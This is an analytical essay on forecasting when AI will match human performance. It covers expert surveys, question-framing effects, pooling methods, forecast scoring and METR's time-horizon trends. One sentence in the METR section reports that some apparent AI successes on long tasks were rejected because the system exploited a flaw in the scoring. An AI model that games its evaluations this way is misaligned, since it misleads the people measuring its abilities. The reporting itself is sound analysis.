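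In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. A test in a working factory is far better evidence than a laboratory video. But at that rate the robot would fail on 20 of every 500 parts, and we can't rank it against Mercedes-Benz's workers without knowing how often they fail. The task is also predictable, since a production line presents the same parts in much the same places every day.

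That month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If most adults could do the tasks without practice, this is well below the human median. Still, a forecaster who assumed in 2025 that such models were irrelevant to robots would need to revise that assumption.

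Neither result ranks a robot against people, so the dates for both capabilities cannot be resolved. McKinsey's clearest error on physical capabilities was its starting level for gross motor skills, which it rated top-quartile in 2017. That was too early, because robots still struggle in cluttered places.

### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

| Capability and level | 2017 date | 2023 date | Verdict on 2017 | Verdict on 2023 |
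|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, median | 2027 at the earliest | 2023 at the earliest | Late | Within range, or nearly |
| Language generation, top quartile | 20 to 25 years after the 2023 date | By the mid-2030s | Late for typed persuasion | Within range or late |
| Logical reasoning, median | About 2043 | About 2023 | Late for stated problems | Unresolvable for everyday problems |
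| Creativity, median | About 2048 | About 2023 | Late on a word test | Unresolvable for paid work |
| Emotional reasoning, median | About 2050 | About 2033 | Late for written situations | Late for written situations |
| Fine motor skill and mobility | No printed year | Not updated | Unresolvable | No date |
| Gross motor skills, top quartile | Already reached | Not updated | Early | No date |

The table seems to show that McKinsey's dates were too late for thinking and too early for physical work. A plausible reason is that language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, while no comparable record exists of what people feel in their hands when they tie a knot. Experts in 2017 couldn't easily have foreseen how much reasoning and social skill would come from training on text.

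The pattern is weaker than it looks, because only some kinds of error can be detected in 2026. A forecast of 2048 can already be shown to be too late if the capability has arrived, but nobody will know whether it was too early until 2048 has passed. A claim that robots have already reached the top quartile can only be wrong by being too early. Most of the cognitive dates in the 2017 column are distant, and the one physical entry with a verdict says the level had already been reached, so the table would lean this way even if McKinsey were equally likely to guess too early or too late.

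The cognitive entries aren't independent evidence either. All eight dates that McKinsey revised moved earlier. If each had independently been as likely to move later as earlier, the chance of all eight moving earlier would be 1 in 256. But the same family of systems improved language, reasoning and creativity together, so the eight revisions are closer to one large surprise than to eight small ones. Robotics could have a surprise of that size next, and a forecaster who adds ten years to every physical date because of the 2017 record would then be badly wrong.

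The evidence supports a narrower claim, that McKinsey's experts underestimated how soon AI would do well at text tasks with clear instructions. It does not yet establish that their dates for dexterity or mobility were too early, so forecasters should keep both ends of the range wide for those capabilities.

### The reply that the dates concern business tasks

McKinsey could object to most of these verdicts. It says its chart compares machines with people on the "business-related tasks required from human workers". Employers don't require workers to list unrelated nouns or compete in olympiads, so success at either doesn't test the forecast.

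The objection is fair for the word test and mostly fair for the mathematics. It is weaker against the persuasion study, in which professional fundraisers did a version of their usual work and the outcome was money for a charity they knew well. The objection also applies to McKinsey's revision. The experts who moved the median date for reasoning to 2023 had no measurements of how AI ranked on a representative set of business tasks, because none existed. Anyone who rejects benchmarks as evidence against the 2017 dates therefore has the same reason to reject expert impressions of ChatGPT as evidence for the new ones.

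GDPval and the Remote Labor Index now allow a rough check on McKinsey's terms. On GDPval's desk tasks, the best model overtook professionals between September 2025 and February 2026. Professionals are a stricter comparison group than all workers, so AI may have passed the global median earlier. Taken at face value, the result means AI reached median performance on such tasks around the end of 2025, roughly 17 years earlier than McKinsey's 2017 estimate for reasoning and two or three years later than its 2023 estimate.

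The best system was still short of parity in November 2026 on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, many of which are creative. If these projects are the right test of creativity at work, McKinsey's revised date of about 2023 was at least three years too early, and its old date of about 2048 may prove 20 years too late.

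## Asking AI researchers and forecasters for dates

Unlike McKinsey, academic surveys and forecasting panels usually publish how many people they asked, the exact questions and the answers. Readers can see how much a date depends on who answered and on the wording of the question, which alone can move the answer by decades.

### Choosing whom to ask

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

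| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |

The median of all 170 replies was 2040, ten years earlier than the median for the most-cited authors. People at the conferences on general AI, who had chosen to work towards this goal, were the most likely to reply and supplied 42 percent of the answers. Giving the four groups equal weight by averaging their medians yields 2047.

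AI researchers, like McKinsey's experts, may not know how well the median worker performs. Forecasters with good track records are used to thinking in probabilities but may know little about the work or the technology. A small panel on the claims-letter question defined earlier could include researchers, forecasters, and insurance managers who have measured their staff's performance.

Surveying more people of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If individual answers have a standard deviation of ten years, the average of 24 answers has a standard error of about two years, and the average of 250 has one of about eight months. Neither figure includes the error from asking the wrong group.

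### Writing the question

Respondents need to know what event would settle the question. One of Müller and Bostrom's experts objected that nobody could say what a "typical human" is. AI Impacts uses a more exact rule for its task questions, counting a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. This rule separates ability from adoption, but it makes dates harder to check because a task could be feasible for years before anyone tries it.

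The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran into a different problem with its panel of AI experts. It described three speeds of AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the fast one best matched events. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of fast progress, but a forecaster certain of moderate progress would also answer 25 percent if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose the fast one. The institute changed the text in late 2025 after readers objected.

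### Asking for a distribution and pooling the answers

An answer that gives only a single year doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. Suppose three experts answer the claims-letter question. For several different years, each expert gives the chance that a system will have passed the test by the end of that year.

| By the end of | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
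| 2028 | 18% | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| 2032 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2035 | 85% | 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 2040 | 95% | 80% | 68% | 81% |
| 2050 | 99% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

If the organiser had asked only for a best guess, the experts might have given the years by which they saw a 50 percent chance of a pass, which were 2030, 2032 and 2035. An insurer who saw only those answers might plan for a pass in the early 2030s. The pooled distribution in the last column is also centred on 2032, but its 80 percent range runs from 2028 to 2050. Under that distribution, the chance of a pass is only 37 percent in the five years from 2031 to 2035 and 33 percent in the years after that.

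The spread of best guesses is so much narrower because it measures only disagreement. For an equally weighted pool,

pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their average dates

Experts can agree closely on a date even when none of them is sure about it. For example, if three experts gave average dates of 2030, 2032 and 2035, and each expert's own distribution had a standard deviation of seven years, the pooled variance would be 49 + 4.2. That gives a standard deviation of 7.3 years, and disagreement between the experts would account for only 8 percent of the variance.

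Averaging the probabilities is the simplest way to pool forecasts, but the average barely changes when a very low answer becomes much lower. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of two forecasters who answer 1 percent and 10 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. If the lower answer drops to 0.1 percent, the average falls only to about 5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2 percent to 1.0 percent. The geometric mean is the better choice if the very confident forecaster has good reasons, but not if the forecaster is merely overconfident. It also fails when anyone answers 0 or 100 percent, as many people in large surveys do.

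Averaging the years is worse because extreme answers distort the result. Some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. The average estimate of the time until there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was therefore about 784,000 years, while the median, which such answers don't distort, was 70. Adamczewski chooses the median because it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but has little confidence that it improves on the average of the probabilities.

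### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
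| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Separate tasks | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 wave should be out soon. The latest published forecasts are still from the 2023 wave, which people answered in October of that year, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

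A response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for a large survey of specialists, but it could bias the results. To avoid hearing only from people with strong views, the organisers described the topic vaguely in their invitations and, in 2023, paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work. When they compared respondents with non-respondents, they found that industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among the respondents. This matters because companies build the most capable systems and their staff may see results early. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would surpass people at everything, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the replies, but it also means that most of the answers were quick impressions.

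Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from an Asian university expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with a first degree from a North American university expected it to take 74. Forecasts did not clearly differ by seniority or number of citations, so greater knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

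The survey's separate tasks are the most useful part for a forecast about one capability, because each comes with a written standard. For the laundry task, which covers fine motor skill, the standard is the median clothing-shop employee. For phone banking, it is to do as well as human operators without annoying customers more than they do. But the standards vary from a bilingual person with no training as a translator, for translation, to the best entrants, for the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Forecasters therefore have to adjust for the difference in standards before comparing the dates for two tasks.

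In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. Researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The dates for the 32 tasks repeated from 2022 moved one year earlier on average, while the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier and the date for "every occupation" 48 years earlier. It is hard to see why the news of 2023 would move the date for "every task" so much more than the date for a typical task, so the distant dates may partly reflect a general mood about AI.

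Grace and colleagues could compare 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks, and the forecast date had moved later for 15 of them. Part of this shift comes from the method, which fits each person's answers with a probability curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and so can't show that a task has already been done. Any task that researchers in 2016 expected by 2022 was bound to get a later date in 2023, whether or not AI had mastered it.

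### A year for a chance, or a chance for a year

Survey designers can ask for points on the same probability distribution in two ways. With a fixed-probability question, they ask in how many years an event will have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. With a fixed-year question, they ask for the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 or 50 years. A person with consistent beliefs would give compatible answers to both, so the format would not matter.

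The question format mattered a great deal in all three AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group said the chance would reach 50 percent in 20 years, while the median respondent in the second group put the chance within 20 years at 30 percent.

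Nobody knows which format gives more accurate dates. The answers may differ because people take hints from the numbers in the question. Mentioning 40 or 50 years may make such a wait seem reasonable, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 10 percent may prompt an early date. Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats, which gives a date that neither group chose.

A panel's organizer should give each format to half the members and publish both results. If the formats give 2031 and 2038 for the claims-letter test, the date is uncertain by at least seven years, however many people answered. Readers of a survey that used only one format can make a rough allowance, because people are likely to give earlier dates in the fixed-probability format than they would in the other.

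### Every task and every occupation

The gap between tasks and occupations is far larger. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The dates for a 50% chance were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

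Differences between the two sets of questions may explain some of the gap between their answers. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked for dates for four jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) and then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. Respondents asked only about "every task" may have pictured a typical one.

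In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task in 45 years, but their median estimates for when machines would take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. These answers are hard to reconcile. In 2023, respondents most often named a job in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated. They may know of difficulties in their own work that outsiders miss, or they may underestimate how difficult other people's work is.

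A third approach gave a date close to the one for tasks. Survey respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, an area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because respondents' areas don't include every task, and AI wouldn't reach human level in all of them until it did so in the slowest.

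Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and got a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. A combined date makes it harder to choose whichever date suits an argument. Of 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for occupations. But the combined date also blends two groups of answers that contradict each other. For the years around 2080 to 2100, the answers about occupations cluster near zero and near certainty, so a date in the middle describes hardly anyone's opinion.

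### Which milestones have arrived

Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, long enough to check some of its dates. Each date in the table is the year by which the pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | 2016 date | What has happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like the median shop employee | About 2022 | A leading research robot of 2022 folded 30 to 40 garments an hour | Too early |
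| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models probably reached this by 2023 or 2024 | About right |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 earned the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, in 2023 | Three years too late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 | Not yet due |
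| Work in retail | 2031 | No full test | Not yet due |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | No agreed test | Open |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025, when the top human score had been 90 | About 25 years too late |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Machines assist with parts of operations | Open |

The truck entry shows why a demonstration doesn't prove that AI can do a whole occupation. The question was about doing the whole job better and more cheaply than a person. That job includes driving on city streets and in bad weather and checking the load, and a fixed motorway route covers only some of that.

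The 2023 survey added a harder mathematical milestone, solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Respondents expected AI to reach it around the middle of the century, about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel. The many AI results on well-known open problems in 2026 suggest that this date was also much too late, though a solution counts only if AI reaches it without human help.

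The researchers' dates were reasonably accurate for everyday language, too early for dexterity, and decades too late for advanced mathematics. They seem to have judged how hard a task would be for AI by how hard it is for people. Few people can win the Putnam, but a machine can practise on millions of problems whose answers it can check. Folding a shirt is easy for nearly everyone but hard for a robot, because the cloth lies differently each time.

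Subtracting ten years from every date in the next survey would therefore make the dates for mathematics more accurate but those for robots less accurate.

### Rating AI on a test that adults take

The OECD used expert judgement more narrowly, asking computer scientists which questions on its Survey of Adult Skills AI could answer. The survey tests the literacy and numeracy of large samples of adults in many countries, with tasks such as finding a rule in a notice or working out a quantity from a chart. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) describes the 2017 pilot, which found that AI already outperformed most adults on basic information processing.

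Thousands of adults have taken the same test, so the experts' judgements about which questions AI can answer translate directly into a rank among people. Most surveys don't allow this comparison. The design's weakness is that the experts predicted the results instead of testing the systems.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts judged that AI could answer about 80 percent of the literacy questions, up from 55 percent in 2016, and about two-thirds of the numeracy questions. Most expected it to answer every question on both tests by 2026. They disagreed more about numeracy, partly because the wording was unclear enough that some imagined one system that had to answer everything and others imagined a separate program for each type of question.

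That date has now come. The literacy projection looks right, since current models can follow long documents and argue successfully with skilled debaters, which is much harder than finding a fact in a notice. Models can also do the arithmetic in the numeracy test, but some questions require reading a picture, such as a scale or a set of packed boxes, and models are less reliable with images than with text. "In full" is also a strict standard. A system that answers each question correctly 98 percent of the time would get a perfect score on a 50-question test only 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). By the looser standard of scoring above nearly all adults, the experts were probably right about both tests.

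The OECD's experts had an easier task than the researchers who forecast when AI would reach the Putnam milestone, because the experts could see every question, looked only five years ahead, and answered when AI could already do most of the test. Other panels should expect to do this well only under similar conditions.

### Forecasts that someone has scored

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. He checked the first results a year later.

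| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected AI to score about 52 percent on MATH in 2025, so it reached that score roughly three years early. But it did slightly worse than they expected on the altered images. They had underestimated progress in reasoning with text much more than progress in general.

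The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test as part of its 2022 tournament on long-term risks, in which superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and subject specialists also answered questions about the next few years. The institute reviewed their accuracy in 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July of that year. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by then, and the AI specialists had given it 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and the AI specialists' was 2030.

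Forecasters often use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the specialists scored 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

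One bad forecast proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The tournament also covered three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The specialists had given the results that occurred probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent, and the superforecasters 9, 7 and 20 percent. Better language models raised all four results together, so the outcomes aren't independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied, which would give 1 in 500 for the specialists and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The evidence amounts to one large surprise about language models, which the superforecasters had considered less likely than the specialists had.

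The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, which also covered subjects other than AI. The superforecasters' good general record therefore didn't help them on AI, possibly because they usually expect little change, which works badly in a fast-moving field.

Experts on the same panel can also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later expert panel run by the institute split over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, with probabilities of 81 percent at the optimistic end and 30 percent at the other. An answer of 81 percent scores 0.04 if AI solves one in time and 0.66 if it doesn't, while an answer of 30 percent scores 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't. The gap is wide either way, so the outcome will clearly show who forecast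 this question better.

### The panel of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, it asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

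These dates seem late given the recent results in mathematics, but the target is demanding. AI has to beat nine out of ten professionals, whereas McKinsey's top level requires beating three out of four workers. In the earlier worked example of a profession, the 90th percentile is 0.37 standard deviations above the 75th. Covering that distance takes about nine months if AI improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year, and more than seven years if it improves by 0.05. AI also has to do this in every such occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. A panel member could expect AI to outperform most accountants in 2028 and still answer 2050 because they expect psychotherapists or diplomats to take that long.

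The dates also assume that the event happens this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will, and gives a median date of 2050 under that assumption. The forecaster then sees only a 40 percent chance of the event happening by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent later. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think the event will probably have happened leaves out the assumption.

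Comparing these answers with the 2022 tournament can't establish that either group changed its mind, because the events being forecast are defined differently and the panels have different members. In 2022, the central date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The newer dates are 13 years earlier for superforecasters and four years later for experts. The June 2026 wave does repeat one question from the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Only repeated questions like this one can distinguish a change of opinion from the effect of asking a different question.

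Experts who expect a much earlier arrival, such as those at the AI Futures Project, rely more on measured trends in what AI systems can do. The panel's median doesn't show these earlier forecasts, so it helps to check the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers before treating 2050 as the field's view.

### How much weight to give a panel

Panels have a great advantage over consultancy charts because other people can find out when a panel is wrong. The Olympiad question had a deadline and the institute recorded the answers, so we know that superforecasters gave the result a 2.3 percent chance. Nearer deadlines give quicker feedback. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, scores a survey about a single year and invites readers to enter the next one. A forecaster who takes part every year learns within a decade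 whether events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, while a single forecast for 2050 gives no feedback for decades.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, conclude that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved so far to judge anyone's calibration. They also note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so more data alone may not resolve these disagreements.

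The framing effects are a more serious objection than the missed benchmarks. A bias in one direction can be measured and partly corrected. But changing the question's format doubles the predicted wait, and asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" adds seven decades, so many respondents probably had no settled belief for the survey to measure. The usual defence is that averaging many guesses cancels their errors, but this only works for errors that differ from person to person, not for an error that the question itself causes in everyone.

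That criticism applies mostly to forecasts of distant, very broad events. Forecasts for single tasks within about ten years were better, at least for everyday language, and these are the ones a capability forecast needs. A panel of 20 well-chosen people is worth convening to estimate, for example, when AI will read claims letters as well as a top-quartile handler. The organiser should give them the measured starting level and sample letters, collect a full distribution from each person in one of the two formats, and ask again every year.

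If the pooled answer gives a 10 percent chance of a pass within two years, the insurer should plan for text-based work as if the chance is at least that high, because several events that panels gave similar odds have happened since 2021. The evidence doesn't support the same adjustment for a robot that repairs the damaged cars. In the one clear result for robots, on laundry, progress was slower than forecast.

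## Projecting dates from measured progress

A forecaster with several years of test results can calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The calculation has five steps: choose a measure of the capability, fit a curve to past results, mark the human level on the same scale, read off when the curve reaches it, and state how wrong that date could be. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, but it still depends on judgement, mostly in the choice of measure and curve.

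### Why test scores need an S-shaped curve

A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so a straight line through rising scores eventually predicts an impossible one. Leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75 percent in December 2024 to 85 percent in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). If scores kept rising by one percentage point a month, they would reach 95 percent in August 2026 and 105 percent in June 2027.

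An S-shaped (logistic) curve avoids this by assuming steady progress in the log-odds of a correct answer. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds rose from 1.10 (75 percent) to 1.73 (85 percent). At the same pace, they would reach 2.94 (95 percent) in about May 2027. If human specialists scored 95 percent, the two curves would reach the human level nine months apart.

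When scores are low, the S-curve gives earlier dates than the straight line. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, leading systems rose from about 5 percent at the start of 2025 to about 25 percent in October. Extended to November 2026, the straight line gives 54 percent and the S-curve gives 83 percent. That month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 percent with tools, 9 points below the S-curve's projection and 20 points above the straight line's.

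### What a saturated test can't show

A test is saturated when the best systems answer nearly everything correctly. In log-odds, going from 97 to 99 percent is as big a step as going from 50 to 75 percent, but on a 200-question test it amounts to four questions, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it. Once a system scores 100 percent, the test can't distinguish a system that can barely answer the hardest question from one that could answer far harder ones, so later scores provide no trend to extrapolate.

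Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster looking ten years ahead would therefore need scores from tests that nobody has written yet. Joining scores from old and new tests into one trend doesn't work, because scoring 60 percent on a hard test takes more ability than scoring 60 percent on an easy one.

A model can also outscore people on a test without matching them at the capability the test is meant to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of language models that outscored people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were useless for most tasks. A curve fitted to that benchmark would have correctly predicted when models would reach the human score, but that was years before they reached human level at the capability itself.

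### METR's time horizon

METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long skilled people need for each. Its 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours. With this range, METR could plot GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

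METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures, which is equivalent to

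odds of success = (H / T)^k

where T is the time a person needs, H is the system's 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the odds are 1 to 1, so the system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average over tasks, and a system can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

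The people in the comparison also lack background knowledge of the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who knows the project might need much less than two hours to do the same work.

METR fits an exponential to the trend in time horizons, which means a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity. The trend doesn't need an S-curve, because task length has no upper limit. METR has also seen no slowdown that would justify one, and small changes in the early data would greatly change the ceiling of a fitted S-curve.

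### The 2026 revisions

METR's original study found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
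| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. Among later models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent to 214 minutes. Part of the faster trend therefore came from changing the tasks, although growth also sped up on the original tasks.

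METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the corrected doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95 percent range of 104 to 158. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for this estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to show its limit.

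The time horizon was approaching saturation too. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, for example because the system had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

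METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth in some capabilities, with weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

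### How solid the trend is

METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

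The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Including the easier range in a trend may make past progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to give more weight to doublings above 30 minutes.

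Witkin objects more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the human sample is small and unrepresentative and that the tasks are unrealistic. For instance, none of the tasks involves working with others, and very few have penalties for mistakes. This weakens any claim that an eight-hour horizon equals a day of a programmer's job. It weakens the evidence for the trend less, since older and newer models were measured on the same tasks.

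### Calculating a date

With a constant doubling time D, the wait until a horizon reaches a target is

t = D × log₂(target / current)

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The target is 20.9 times the current horizon, or 4.38 doublings. Reaching it would take 17.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 31 months if it doubles every seven.

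Uncertainty about today's horizon also affects the projected dates. The table starts from the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and uses a four-month doubling time.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end) | 5.1 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | July 2026 |

The doubling time ranges from 104 to 158 days, which adds further error. Starting from 12 hours, that range gives a wait of 13 to 20 months. A forecaster who publishes only "May 2027" hides how uncertain the date is.

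To place a human level on this scale, a forecaster needs to know how often people succeed at tasks of a given length. If an employer's median programmer completes 80% of day-long tasks without help, the matching target for AI is an 80% horizon of eight hours, measured on that employer's kind of task. The top-quartile programmer might complete 90% of them, which would raise the target to a 90% horizon of eight hours.

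### Requiring 80 percent success

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on k, which measures how steeply success falls with task length. If k is 0.86, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, because 4^(1/0.86) is about 5. The system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours then has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

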